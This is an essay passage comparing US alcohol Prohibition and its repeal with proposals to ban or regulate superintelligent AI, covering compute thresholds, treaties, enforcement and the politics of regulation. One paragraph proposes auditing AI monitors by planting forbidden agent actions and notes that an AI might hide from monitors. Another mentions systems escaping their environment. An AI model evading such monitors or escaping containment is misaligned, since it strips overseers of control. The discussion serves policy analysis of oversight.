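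Better methods also keep reducing the computing needed for a given ability. Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the requirement had halved roughly every eight months. If that continued for four years, what took 3,200 chips would take 50, which would fit in a small room. A fixed computing threshold would then miss dangerous systems, whereas the Volstead Act's 0.5% alcohol limit at least meant the same thing in 1933 as in 1920. Lawmakers could lower the threshold each year, but it would then cover thousands of universities and small companies, and enforcement would begin to resemble the hunt for illegal stills.

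Open-weight models are a separate problem, because their developers have published the weights and no raid can recover copies that are already all over the world. The bill covers possession as well as development, so under a literal reading, anyone who had downloaded an open model with one of the six traits would be breaking the law. The Volstead Act, by contrast, let people keep and drink the alcohol they already had at home. Prosecutors would presumably leave people who had downloaded a model alone, but McGirr's evidence is a reason not to rely on that, because when too many people break a law, officials can choose whom to punish.

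Foreign producers undermined Prohibition from the start. Canada let ships load liquor for the United States until 1930, although American diplomats spent years asking it to stop. A foreign AI company could serve its customers over the internet without shipping anything. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, calls the fear that China would carry on alone one of the main arguments against strict limits. Sanders responds that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. President Trump told the United Nations the same week that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that whoever won superintelligence would win.

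Supporters of a ban mostly accept that one country cannot do this alone. MIRI makes this point in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, its analysis of a milder Senate bill, arguing that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. MIRI's governance team has drafted a treaty that would halt dangerous advances and leave current applications in use (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel has introduced a bill drawn up by ControlAI, though Pinsent Masons notes in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* that bills from individual members rarely become law.

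A treaty would require each side to check what the other's chips were doing without learning its secrets, which nobody can yet do well. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* proposes that government and industry build a fully verifiable data centre, along with test sites and prizes for the equipment. This work would take years and be useful under almost any AI law, which is an argument for starting before anyone has agreed on a treaty. The drys looked for ways to enforce their law only after it took effect.

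### Prohibit it, or prepare for it?

*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Miotti and colleagues at ControlAI, proposes keeping superintelligence from being built for 20 years. It would also forbid steps towards it, such as AI that improves other AI and systems that can break out of the environment their developers have put them in. Miotti argues for a ban now because nobody knows how to control a system much more capable than people, and a company that gets it wrong will not get a second attempt. The ban would also be easiest to enforce now, while few companies can afford to break it.

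The computing figures support that last claim, but only up to a point. If the computing needed to build a dangerous system keeps falling, a ban can only delay such systems unless policing becomes steadily more intrusive. At the rate Ho and colleagues measured, the computing needed would halve 30 times in twenty years, a reduction of about a billionfold. Methods will surely not improve that much, but a much smaller fall would put today's largest models within reach of a modest company.

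The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor start from the falling cost and reach the opposite conclusion. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, as a tool that people can keep control of without drastic measures. Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation, the policy of keeping powerful AI in a few approved hands. They argue that the knowledge needed to build such models is already widespread, so governments could enforce the policy only with ever harsher measures. If governments succeeded, everyone would depend on a few similar models, and one flaw could affect all of them at once. Society would also have no experience with powerful AI outside those approved hands, and would be badly prepared when somebody leaked or built such a system. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means strengthening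 likely targets of attack, such as software and public health.

The history of Prohibition supports Narayanan and Kapoor on enforcement. Harsher penalties and stronger poison came in the second half of the 1920s, after milder measures had failed, and neither restored obedience. But their argument about resilience works much better for misuse than for loss of control. Hospitals and software companies can prepare for criminals who have good tools. It is unclear what preparation would help against a system that could outthink the people preparing. Narayanan and Kapoor do not try to answer this because they consider superintelligence, as usually described, incoherent. They also reject the possibility of a sudden leap in ability. METR's finding that AI is now speeding up its own development makes such a leap harder to rule out than it was when they wrote.

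Their case should be convincing to someone who puts the chance of such a leap near zero, but probably not to someone who puts it at 10%, even after reading about the 1920s. Either person could support checking what the largest data centres are doing, because there are few of them and checking costs little.

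## What Prohibition did to drinking, health and crime

By 1933 most voters had decided that Prohibition was a failure, and most people still think so. They may mean that it didn't reduce drinking, that it did more harm than good, or that the public turned against it. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a law can cut drinking sharply and still do more harm than good, and voters can turn against a law that benefits them.

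### Estimating drinking without sales records

Tax records show roughly how much alcohol Americans bought before 1920 and after 1933. Illegal sales during Prohibition left no such records, so researchers estimate drinking in those years from the harm it caused. They rely mostly on four sets of official statistics, all of which can be misleading.

| Record | What can distort it |
|---|---|
| Deaths from cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver | Usually follows years of heavy drinking, so it reveals little about moderate drinkers |
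| Deaths from alcoholism | Doctors could name another cause to spare the family; poisoned liquor adds to the count |
| Arrests for drunkenness | Depends on how strict the police are |
| Mental hospital admissions for alcoholic psychosis | Depends on how many beds there are and whom doctors send |

The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel used all four series in a 1991 paper, *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*. They estimated how far each series moved when drinking changed, using the years that also had tax figures. Then they calculated how much drinking would normally have produced each series' value in each dry year.

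A simplified version shows the idea. Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, fitted a straight line to American figures from 1900–1919 and 1935–1950:

cirrhosis deaths per 100,000 people ≈ 0.94 + 1.85 × litres of pure alcohol per person per year

Cirrhosis deaths averaged 7.3 per 100,000 people during Prohibition, which corresponds to drinking 3.4 litres of alcohol. They averaged 11.5 in the rest of the century up to 1997, which corresponds to 5.7 litres. By this crude estimate, Americans drank 40% less during Prohibition.

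In their fuller calculation, Miron and Zwiebel estimate that drinking fell to about 30% of its earlier level when Prohibition began, then rose to 60 or 70% within several years. Drinking just after repeal, when tax records resumed, was about the same as in the last years of Prohibition.

The method assumes that a given amount of drinking did the same damage in 1927 as in 1910, which is doubtful. Deaths from alcoholism rose from about 1 per 100,000 in 1920 to about 4 in 1927, while deaths from cirrhosis stayed near 7. Worse liquor, rather than more drinking, probably caused some of the extra alcoholism deaths, so drinking may have recovered less than the estimates suggest.

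People also changed what they drank. A bootlegger's main expense is avoiding detection, and beer takes up far more room per drink than whiskey, so its price rose more. The Cato Institute's *Alcohol Prohibition Was a Failure* cites figures in which the price of beer rose by more than 700% and that of spirits by 270%. Prices in general rose by up to 75% over roughly the same period, so in real terms the price of spirits a little more than doubled and that of beer rose four- or fivefold. The institute concludes that Americans drank more spirits than before the ban. The historian Jack Blocker thinks spirits made a strong comeback but never regained their earlier volume. Nobody has the sales figures to settle this, but in both accounts people drank much less beer.

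### How much of the fall the ban explains

The death rate from cirrhosis almost halved between 1915 and 1925. Several well-known accounts credit Prohibition, but Dills and Miron found that the rate began to fall in 1908, fell faster from about 1916, and had almost reached its 1920 level by 1919. State bans don't seem to have caused this early decline, because the rate fell most steeply in wet states such as New York, Pennsylvania and New Jersey.

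The two economists then used death rates from each state between 1900 and 1997 to estimate what would have happened in the 1920s without the national ban. Cirrhosis develops slowly, so in their model each year's rate depends heavily on the previous year's. They also accounted for liquor taxes, incomes, the age of the population, and the British cirrhosis rate, as a stand-in for changing attitudes to drink. They concluded that Prohibition reduced cirrhosis deaths by 10 to 20%.

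That is a summary of many estimates, which range from a 31% reduction to a 21% increase. The answer depends on what caused the sharp fall of 1917 to 1919, which is hard to isolate. Congress restricted distilling and brewing, but immigration had also collapsed, and the influenza epidemic of 1918 killed people who might otherwise have died of cirrhosis. If the wartime restrictions caused most of the fall, the drys deserve credit for a reduction of more than 20%. Dills and Miron doubt that they did, partly because Congress spent nothing on enforcing them. The model also has to assume that drinking would have stayed low after the war without a ban, but the prosperous 1920s might well have revived it.

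Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, went further and wrote that Prohibition had a "modest and possibly even a positive" effect on drinking, meaning the ban may have increased it. Miron suggested that heavy drinkers may care little about price, that the ban may have made alcohol more attractive, or that prices rose less than people think. The added attraction may explain drinking by college students, but it is hard to see why it would apply to a factory worker who could no longer afford beer.

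### The case for Prohibition as public health

Blocker gave the best-known defence of Prohibition's results in a 2006 review for the *American Journal of Public Health*, since reprinted as Skeptic's *Did Prohibition Really Work?*. Blocker argues that the ban partly succeeded as a public health measure. In 1916 the country had 1,300 breweries making full-strength beer, and ten years later it had none. The number of legal liquor retailers fell by 90%. The saloon, where men had done much of their drinking, never really came back.

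Blocker's main evidence comes from after repeal, when sales were legal and the government could count them again. Americans of drinking age then bought an average of about 1.2 US gallons (4.5 litres) of pure alcohol a year, compared with 2.6 gallons before Prohibition. Consumption did not pass its old peak until the early 1970s. In a 1939 poll, 42% of respondents said they never drank. Blocker argues that part of a generation grew up not drinking because of Prohibition, an effect that annual figures for the 1920s would not show.

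Poverty also reduced drinking in the 1930s. Illegal stills kept operating after repeal, so the legal figures understate what people drank. *Urban Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka, 2020) offers a rough check on the effect of poverty. Sales of cigarettes, which no law had restricted, fell by about 15% between 1929 and 1933, while alcohol sales in 1934 were 63% below their 1910 peak. A gap that large suggests that the Depression was not the whole explanation, although smokers may have been more reluctant than drinkers to cut back. The habit argument is harder to test, because nobody polled Americans about abstinence before 1920.

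### Infant deaths and poisoned adults

Repeal is easier to study than the ban. The national ban took effect in every state on the same day, but after 1933 states and counties could choose whether to allow alcohol sales. By 1935, 2,120 counties allowed at least some sales and 991 did not, so researchers can compare places with different laws in the same year.

*Infant Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (Jacks, Pendakur and Shigeoka, 2021) tracks infant deaths in American counties from 1933 to 1939. It separates dry counties with a wet neighbour from those surrounded by other dry counties, since people could drive across the line to buy liquor. Infant mortality rose by 4.0% in counties that went wet and by 4.7% in dry counties next to them, which together amounts to about 27,000 extra infant deaths.

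A model in the economists' earlier work offers a possible reason why the dry neighbours did slightly worse. Counties that voted to go wet tended to be places where many people had already been drinking illegally, so legal sales made less difference there.

Doctors did not warn pregnant women about alcohol in the 1930s, and the US Surgeon General first did so in 1981, so well-informed mothers were not avoiding drink and distorting the study's comparison. But there are no records of how much any of these women drank, and some of the deaths may have happened because fathers spent the housekeeping money on drink or became violent. The counties also chose their own laws, and although the method removes lasting differences between them, something else may have been changing in the places that went wet. The estimates have also proved sensitive to method. In the first version, Jacks and colleagues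 (2017) put the toll at 13,665, about half the later figure.

Being born in a wet place may also have harmed people's health later in life. *Later-Life Mortality and the Repeal of Federal Prohibition* (Jacks, Pendakur and colleagues, 2023) found that people born in wet states in the 1930s had a 3.3% higher death rate between 1990 and 2004 than people born in dry ones. It is hard to attribute an effect to one law after sixty years, but the result fits what doctors now know about alcohol in pregnancy.

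Adults in the cities gained from repeal because they could buy liquor that wouldn't poison them. In their urban study, Jacks and colleagues examined deaths from 25 causes in 963 cities between 1933 and 1936. In cities that went wet, deaths from accidents other than car crashes fell by 11.6%, or about 3,300 a year. The researchers attribute the fall mainly to fewer people drinking wood alcohol and similar poisons, but the category also includes drownings and lightning strikes, and nobody counted the poisonings separately.

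The 27,000 infant deaths over six years average 4,500 a year, compared with 3,300 fewer accidental deaths a year, so repeal seems to have caused somewhat more deaths than it prevented in the short run. The balance could change if researchers could count poisonings outside the cities, or the cirrhosis that appeared years later.

### Did Prohibition cause more murders?

The best-known chart of Prohibition's effects shows the national murder rate climbing until 1933 and then falling. In *Violence and the U.S. Prohibition of Drugs and Alcohol*, Miron (1999) used national murder rates for most of the twentieth century and found that murders rose when the government enforced its alcohol and drug laws more heavily. Miron's explanation is that people in an illegal trade can't sue each other, so they settle disputes by force.

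Much of the rise in the murder rate shown in the chart did not happen. The Census Bureau collected death records from only ten states in 1900 and added others until 1933, when it covered all of them. The states that joined just before Prohibition had particularly high murder rates. Suppose ten states have 4 murders per 100,000 people and ten others of the same size have 10. When the bureau adds the second ten to the first, the "national" rate rises from 4 to 7 with no increase in murders. The criminologist Douglas Eckberg corrected for this in 1995, and the dramatic crime wave disappeared.

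The economist Emily Owens compared states, more than 30 of which restricted alcohol before 1920 and a few of which kept their bans after 1933. Owens (2011), in *Are Underground Markets Really More Violent?*, found that murder rates did not rise on average when alcohol became illegal. In dry states, murders were more common where more people had supported legal alcohol. A ban could therefore have made a hard-drinking city more violent and a sober farming state safer, leaving the average unchanged. Owens argues in LSE's *Evidence from Prohibition shows that legalizing marijuana and ending the black market* (2014) that a fall in drunken killings essentially offset the extra killings by gangs.

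Victims' ages suggest that alcohol bans shifted the mix of murders from drunken quarrels towards gang disputes. Gang disputes mostly kill young men, while drunken quarrels kill people of all ages. Owens (2014), in *The American Temperance Movement and Market-Based Violence*, found that as bans spread, murder victims were increasingly concentrated around their twenties. Livingston (2016) studied city murders from 1911 to 1929 and found that state bans reduced them as soon as enforcement began, but had no measurable effect after three years, perhaps because bootleggers needed that long to get organised.

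The main weakness of comparing states is that the national ban took effect everywhere at once. Owens therefore mostly measures the effects of earlier state laws, many of which let people order liquor by mail and so gave gangs less to fight over. García-Jimeno estimates from data on cities during Prohibition that enforcement raised the murder rate by 15%, but this estimate concerns how strictly police acted, not whether a ban existed. So Prohibition quite possibly made Chicago more dangerous, but the evidence that it made the whole country more dangerous is weak.

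### Was it worth it?

Drinking fell, and the ban probably prevented slightly more deaths than it caused. But whether it was worthwhile also depends on harms that don't appear in death records. Federal revenue from spirits fell from $365 million in 1919 to less than $13 million in 1929, and revenue from beer fell from $117 million to almost nothing. Thousands of people went to jail, and the police became easier to bribe.

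People also lost something they enjoyed, and defenders and critics of Prohibition disagree mostly about whether to count that loss. Public health researchers generally give no weight to the pleasure of drinking. Economists generally do, on the grounds that most people who drink have decided it is worth the money and the risk. Better estimates of cirrhosis will not settle that disagreement. Infant deaths matter more to it than cirrhosis deaths do, because babies did not choose to drink.

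*The Creation of the National Institute on Alcohol Abuse and Alcoholism* quotes a commission that found less problem drinking in the early 1920s, but also that many Americans thought Prohibition an intolerable restriction of their freedom. Blocker thinks the Depression turned voters against it, since they had elected Herbert Hoover, who supported Prohibition, in 1928, when the gangs were already well known. On either account, voters could have rejected the law while being right about its effect on drinking, though few could have known much about the lives it saved.

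### Benefits nobody could see

Prohibitionists expected the end of the liquor trade to cure most of the country's social problems. On the eve of Prohibition, the evangelist Billy Sunday announced that the slums would soon be a memory, that prisons would become factories, and that "Hell will be forever for rent". Levine and Reinarman quote the sermon in *From Prohibition to Regulation* to show that prohibitionists were not running a health campaign. A fall of 10 to 20% in cirrhosis deaths would have looked like failure to anyone who had believed such promises.

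The reduction would also have been hard to notice. In a country of about 115 million people, it meant roughly 900 to 2,100 fewer deaths a year, and neither the people who were spared nor their families knew it. Economists first estimated the effect of repeal on infant deaths in 2017, more than eighty years after the country voted on repeal.

Newspapers could name and photograph the victims of Prohibition, and interview those who survived. In October 1928, wood alcohol killed 25 people in New York in three days. On Valentine's Day 1929, gunmen killed seven men in a Chicago garage. In 1930, a contaminated batch of Jamaica ginger, a patent medicine that poor people drank for its alcohol, paralysed the legs of tens of thousands, and bad liquor blinded others.

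The newspapers were based in large cities, which made this worse. Jacks and colleagues suggest that people got their picture of Prohibition, then and since, from reports about the largest cities, where enforcement was weakest and drinking most open. A reader in a small town that had mostly stopped drinking would have got the impression from the papers that the rest of the country had not.

### What could show that AI rules are working?

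This problem is extreme for a law that prevents an AI catastrophe, because nobody sees the catastrophe that was avoided. Leicht's complaint that AI safety has no equivalent of road deaths applies to the public as well as to campaigners. Voters will see a rule's drawbacks, such as a delayed product or a higher price, but will have to take the benefit on trust. Advocates therefore need figures that change within a year or two and that ordinary people can understand.

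Incident reports are the obvious way to measure whether AI safety rules are working. From 2027 California must publish an anonymised annual summary of the incidents that developers report under its safety law. But the totals could mislead, as the murder chart did, because they will rise when more companies start reporting or when staff look harder for incidents. The state could avoid this by tracking the same group of companies from year to year and sorting incidents by severity. Publishing how long each company took to notice a problem would also help, because that time should fall if the rules are working, even while the number of reports grows.

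Audits could produce a more direct measure. An auditor might secretly plant forbidden actions in a company's systems, such as an AI agent copying files it shouldn't touch, and publish how many the company's monitors caught. People would understand "seven out of ten" without knowing machine learning, and a bad score would reveal a weakness before anyone was hurt. A company might prepare for the test the way schools prepare for inspections, so the auditor would have to keep changing it. Even a perfect score would not prove that the monitors could catch an AI clever enough to hide from them.

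Whoever does the measuring also has to be independent. OpenAI based its "critical" cyber warning on a published scale, but the company had written that scale itself and had reportedly dismantled the team that applied it. METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's models are improving is easier to trust because it came from outside the company. But it measures how quickly the danger may be growing, and advocates defending a safety law will also need a number that the law can improve.

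## How repeal was won

After the 1928 election, drys held about four-fifths of the seats in the Senate and three-quarters of those in the House, but the amendment was repealed five years later. Most of the campaigners who beat them were not brewers or distillers. Kyvig (1979) writes in *Repealing National Prohibition* that the liquor trade's opposition faded once the amendment passed, because overturning it seemed impossible.

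### Rich men against the amendment

William Stayton, a lawyer and former naval officer, founded the Association Against the Prohibition Amendment (AAPA) in 1918. His main objection was that Prohibition gave the federal government powers that belonged to the states. By 1926 the association claimed 750,000 members, according to Gale's *Papers of the Association Against the Prohibition Amendment*, but it had changed few votes in Congress.

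Pierre du Pont, who had led both his family's chemical company and General Motors, joined the Association Against the Prohibition Amendment (AAPA) in the mid-1920s. Dighe, in *Pierre S. du Pont and the Making of an Anti-Prohibition Activist*, credits him with turning it into an organised and well-funded publicity operation. Du Pont and his brothers Irénée and Lammot reorganised the AAPA in 1928 with John Raskob, who had managed the finances of both companies. That summer Al Smith, the Democratic candidate for president, made Raskob chairman of the party's national committee. The party was short of money, and Raskob lent it a great deal.

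Du Pont claimed that if the United States taxed liquor as Britain did, it could abolish the income tax. After repeal, the dry writer Fletcher Dobyns argued that millionaires had bought the repeal campaign in order to cut their own taxes. Taxes clearly mattered to du Pont, but Dighe finds that he had several motives, and other wealthy critics worried more about the law itself. James Wadsworth, a Republican senator from New York, wrote to a friend in 1926 that unless something changed "the whole government will be disgraced". Many businessmen who fought for repeal had approved of the ban when it began.

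The AAPA's new research department studied how other countries controlled alcohol. Schrad (2007), in *Constitutional Blemishes*, describes pamphlets that used Finland and Norway as warnings and praised Britain's limits on opening hours and Denmark's high taxes. Du Pont published his own plan for the United States, modelled on Sweden, where private companies sold liquor under state regulation. This helped the wets answer one of the drys' best arguments, that repeal would bring back the saloon.

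Wets were no more careful with numbers than drys had been. One AAPA pamphlet put the liquor taxes lost between 1920 and 1931 at $11 billion. Those taxes raised about $480 million in 1919, under high wartime rates, and twelve years at that level would have raised less than $6 billion.

### Pauline Sabin takes over "home protection"

Pauline Sabin, a New York heiress who sat on the Republican National Committee, had supported Prohibition because she thought it would be good for her two sons. She changed her mind partly because she kept meeting politicians who voted dry and then drank at dinner. Ella Boole, the president of the WCTU, often told Congress that she spoke for American women, and in May 1929 Sabin founded the Women's Organization for National Prohibition Reform (WONPR) to disprove that claim.

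At first the WONPR talked about personal liberty and the limits of federal power, but it did much better once it turned Frances Willard's old "home protection" argument against the drys. Sabin's speakers said Prohibition now endangered the home, because speakeasies had made drinking fashionable among the young and children were growing up with contempt for the law. The WCTU found this hard to answer, since it had always asked people to judge liquor laws by what they did to families.

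The organisation also copied the WCTU's methods: canvassing door to door, circulating petitions and questioning candidates. By 1931 it claimed more members than the WCTU, and by 1933 about 1.5 million. Joining was free, so those figures overstate its active strength. But politicians had assumed since 1920 that women would vote dry as a bloc, and a large women's organisation on the wet side was enough to end that assumption.

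Sabin's claims about families have not all held up. The crime wave she blamed on Prohibition was mostly a product of bad statistics, and infant deaths rose after 1933 in the counties that allowed alcohol sales again. Nobody had those figures in 1930. Voters had to choose between two groups of respectable women who both said they were protecting children, but one group was defending a law that people could see being broken.

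### A commission that disagreed with itself

Herbert Hoover had promised in 1928 to set up a commission to study Prohibition. He appointed eleven members under George Wickersham, a former attorney general, and they reported in January 1931 after twenty months of work. The Wickersham Commission's *Report on the Enforcement of the Prohibition Laws of the United States* (1931) described corruption that sometimes involved the police and prosecutors of whole communities. The commission found that people of high standing drank openly in homes, clubs and hotels. It also said that the law could not work without public support in the states, which the law plainly lacked in much of the country.

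The Wickersham Commission's *Conclusions and Recommendations* nevertheless opposed repeal, and even opposed legalising light wine and beer. Its members were divided. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Dean Pound Votes for Prohibition Moderated*, two of them wanted repeal, while others, including the dean of Harvard Law School, wanted a milder law. Schrad counts six who supported something like the Swedish system in their separate statements. He explains that members who thought the ban had failed still agreed to give it another try because repeal required changing the Constitution, which they expected to take many years, if it happened at all.

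The White House first released a summary of the Wickersham Commission's report that emphasised the commission's opposition to repeal, but journalists then read the full report. Time called it "one colossal job of weaseling", and the columnist Franklin P. Adams mocked it in a verse reprinted in the National Law Enforcement Officers Memorial Fund's *The Wickersham Commission and its effect on Prohibition*: "Prohibition is an awful flop. We like it." The drys had an official recommendation in their favour, but for the next two years the wets could quote the report's own evidence that enforcement was failing.

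### The League runs down

Wayne Wheeler died in September 1927, and the Anti-Saloon League never found another lobbyist whom Congress feared as much. By then William Anderson, who led the New York branch, had gone to prison over his handling of League funds, and Congress had investigated the organisation's accounts. Westerville Public Library's *The Unraveling of National Prohibition* explains that churchgoers gave the League less because they thought they had already won.

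The League's leaders also disagreed about what to do with their victory. Ernest Cherrington, who ran its publishing, thought the law would last only if each generation learned not to drink. Wheeler wanted to spend the League's money on lobbying and enforcement. When the League's superintendent died in 1924, Cherrington hoped to succeed him, but Wheeler got his own candidate, Francis Scott McBride, elected. Time's *To Make a Better Country* describes the compromise the leaders reached after Wheeler's death. Cherrington, whose supporters wanted to advertise sobriety the way companies advertised tomato soup, got a new department for publicity and education. McBride kept his post and told politicians that only drys could expect the League's help.

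Cherrington was probably right, but by then it was late to start. A man who turned 21 in 1928 had been about 12 when the saloons closed. He had no adult experience of the saloons the law was meant to abolish, and he had spent his youth reading about bootleggers.

The best-known dry after Wheeler was James Cannon, a Methodist bishop from Virginia who had helped turn much of the South against Smith in 1928. In 1929 newspapers revealed that he had gambled on shares through a disreputable broker. Stories followed about his hoarding flour during the war and his relations with his secretary, whom he married in 1930. A grand jury then indicted him over campaign money from 1928, but a jury acquitted him in 1934, after repeal. These scandals were especially damaging to a lobby that had asked the country to obey its moral judgement.

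The League's tie to the Republicans did more lasting damage. In 1917 exactly the same share of each party in the House had voted for the amendment, and the League had always been willing to help dry candidates from either party. When the Democrats nominated Smith, it campaigned for Hoover, who won 58% of the vote. Schrad writes that people took this as a mandate to keep Prohibition. The election was also the first in which the two parties' presidential candidates stood clearly on opposite sides of Prohibition.

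The Depression then turned voters against the Republicans for reasons unrelated to drink. Dry organisations supported Hoover again in 1932 because they had nobody else to support. About a week before the convention that renominated Hoover, John D. Rockefeller Jr. announced that he now favoured repeal. He was a teetotaller whose family had given the League at least $350,000. That November Franklin Roosevelt won in a landslide, and voters, many of them thinking about unemployment, removed more than a hundred dry members of Congress.

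### Taxes, opinion and the landslide

Economists and historians disagree about which of these changes mattered most. Boudreaux and Pritchard argue in *The Price of Prohibition* that Congress backed repeal because it wanted revenue. They find that income tax receipts, adjusted for falling prices, dropped from $2.4 billion in 1930 to under $1 billion in 1933. If income tax revenue had allowed Congress to give up liquor taxes in 1917, its collapse gave Congress a reason to want them back.

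Congress could have satisfied most drinkers without political damage by no longer enforcing the ban, as states had done with their old laws against adultery. But the Treasury could not openly tax a trade that the Constitution forbade, so liquor had to be legal to bring in revenue. A leading wet in the House admitted in 1934 that repeal would have taken at least ten years longer without the revenue argument. Liquor taxes rose from 2% of federal revenue in 1933 to 13% by 1936. The du Ponts were disappointed, though, because income tax rates fell only for people earning up to $20,000 a year.

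The revenue argument explains why repeal came in 1933 better than it explains why so many people were ready for it. Schrad sorted nearly 2,600 magazine articles on alcohol policy by whether they favoured Prohibition, and found the favourable share had fallen below a third by 1925, well before the crash. García-Jimeno's study of American cities suggests that residents had been learning about the drawbacks of enforcement throughout the decade. Several states, including New York and Wisconsin, had dropped their own enforcement laws before the Depression began.

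Most of the apparent swing toward repeal in the *Literary Digest* polls during the Depression came from moderates who had to choose a side. In 1930, 40% of the people who returned the magazine's ballots wanted repeal, 30% wanted to keep the law as it stood, and 29% chose a middle option, to allow light wine and beer. The 1932 ballot left out the middle option, and about 73% chose repeal while about 27% chose to keep the law. The drys had forced a similar choice on moderates by refusing any compromise on beer. The states' votes in 1933 divided in almost the same proportion as the 1932 poll.

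Munger and Schaller argue in *The Prohibition-Repeal Amendments* (1997) that citizens' preferences did not change wholesale between the two amendments. They compared the states whose legislatures supported Prohibition in 1919 with the states whose voters supported repeal in 1933. In their account, liquor producers failed to organise effectively in 1919, when moral and economic arguments both favoured the drys. An employer could believe that drinking was wrong and that sober workers were better for business. By 1933 the two arguments conflicted, because the same employer might still disapprove of drink but want the tax revenue and jobs that legal liquor would bring.

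This is a useful explanation of how a coalition can dissolve without anyone changing their morals, but the comparison is weaker evidence that opinion stayed the same. Comparing states can explain why Kansas was drier than New York in both years, but the ranking would look much the same if every state had become 30 points wetter. Legislators' votes in 1919 are also a poor guide to what citizens thought.

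Michigan offers a more direct test, since its voters decided questions about alcohol in both periods. In April 1919, more than 60% voted against letting beer and wine return. In November 1932, only about 32% voted to keep the state's dry law, and the following April only 24% voted for dry delegates. Some of the shift came from new voters, including immigrants' children and women who had not voted before 1919. But so large a shift must also include many people who had voted dry and later changed their minds about the law, whatever they thought about drinking.

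Roosevelt's victory mattered most for its effect on politicians already in office, including those about to leave. The Congress that proposed repeal had been elected in 1930 and sat until March 1933.

| Date | Chamber and proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1932 | Senate, a plan to put repeal to the people | 15 | 55 |
| March 1932 | House, a plan to let the states reconsider the amendment | 187 | 227 |
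| 5 December 1932 | House, repeal | 272 | 144 |
| 16 February 1933 | Senate, repeal | 63 | 23 |
| 20 February 1933 | House, repeal | 289 | 121 |

The December vote in the House fell six short of the required two-thirds, with 79 former drys voting for repeal. Thirteen months after rejecting the idea by more than three to one, the Senate approved repeal by almost three to one, with nearly the same members.

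### Around the legislatures

Article V of the Constitution lets Congress choose whether state legislatures or special state conventions ratify an amendment. Congress had chosen legislatures for the first twenty amendments. Wets distrusted the legislatures because they favoured rural districts and many of their members had voted dry for years. *Liquor Laws and Constitutional Conventions* (Davis, 2008) traces the interest in conventions to an eccentric court ruling. In 1930 William Clark, a federal judge in New Jersey, declared the Eighteenth Amendment invalid because legislatures had ratified it. The Supreme Court reversed him within months. Clark had written that he hoped his opinion would draw attention to conventions even if other judges rejected it. It did, and by 1932 both parties' platforms called for them.

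The Senate Judiciary Committee still chose ratification by state legislatures. Its spokesman, John Blaine, argued that special elections for convention delegates were a needless expense in a depression, and Thomas Walsh of Montana warned that conventions would delay ratification by at least two years. The AAPA was so angry that it threatened to withdraw its support, and the full Senate overruled the committee. The Senate also voted 33 to 32 to remove a clause that would have let Congress regulate or ban saloons. Drys and some moderate wets wanted the clause as protection against the old saloon, while the AAPA and WONPR thought it would allow federal control to return.

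Nobody knew what would happen if a dry legislature refused to call a convention. Some congressmen suggested that Congress could set up the conventions itself, and New Mexico's legislature ordered its officials to resist any such attempt "to the utmost". The question never reached a court, because the legislatures acted faster than anyone had expected. Some scheduled the convention just two weeks after the election.

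Most states also elected their delegates in a way that removed the rural advantage. Ohio and 24 others chose all of them by statewide vote, so a ballot in Cleveland counted as much as one in a farming county. Wisconsin's branch of the League conceded defeat as soon as the legislature chose this method. Voters knew which delegates were wet and which were dry, so each state in effect held a referendum on repeal.

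Legal beer sales resumed on 7 April 1933, before most people had voted on repeal. Roosevelt had asked Congress to legalise beer nine days after taking office, and a bill allowing 3.2% beer became law within another nine days. *The Politics of Beer*, a study of the congressional votes, finds that special interests and party loyalty were particularly important in passing the bill.

Michigan had voted four days earlier, electing 99 wet delegates and one dry, who won his rural county by 236 votes. New York voted 88% for repeal. The drys had expected to win Indiana in June but lost it by two to one. In July they lost Alabama and Arkansas by three to two. Repeal won more narrowly in Tennessee, where Memphis supplied the winning margin. Arizona's drys gave up and nominated no delegates. Even Maine, the first dry state, voted for repeal by about two to one in September.

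On 7 November Ohio, Pennsylvania and Utah chose wet delegates, which gave repeal enough states for ratification. Only North and South Carolina voted dry. The conventions were formalities, and in Massachusetts one delegate urged his colleagues to vote without appointing committees. Utah became the thirty-sixth state to ratify on 5 December 1933, 288 days after Congress had proposed the amendment, compared with 395 days for the Eighteenth Amendment.

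### Why thirteen states could not hold

The drys needed to win only thirteen states to block repeal, and they had counted on this for years. But the rule could protect a minority only if it was concentrated enough to form a majority in thirteen states. About 27% of voters nationally supported the drys in 1933, and they were spread across the country and outvoted in nearly every state. To carry a state, the drys had to do about 23 points better there than they did nationally.

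Rural overrepresentation in state legislatures had helped hide the drys' weakness among voters. In Illinois, a dry minority could block wet laws for a decade because its districts had too many seats. That advantage disappeared in most states once voters chose the delegates to the ratifying conventions. Prohibition's supporters had made it hard to repeal, but they had not made sure they could win a vote on it in thirteen states, the number needed to block repeal.

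Drys complained that the vote was unfair. At the Indiana convention, one of the few with a real debate, dry delegates said that voters had acted out of economic distress. McBride accused the Roosevelt administration of coercion. Their complaint had some merit, because several states voted when a quarter of the workforce was unemployed and politicians were promising that liquor taxes would bring relief. But the drys had won their own amendment during a war, by telling people that beer was German and that distilling wasted bread. In Schrad's account, both reversals followed the same process, in which a crisis turns everyone's attention to one side of an issue and politicians adopt whichever drastic proposal is ready.

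### The AI industry after the midterms

Unlike the brewers of 1920, opponents of AI regulation have a legal, growing business to pay for their campaign. Leading the Future and its rival, Public First, raised far more than the $79 million that AI super PACs spent on House and Senate races in 2026. Some of the difference probably went to state races and staff, but tens of millions of dollars should be left for 2028, a presidential election year. The donors could easily replace the money already spent.

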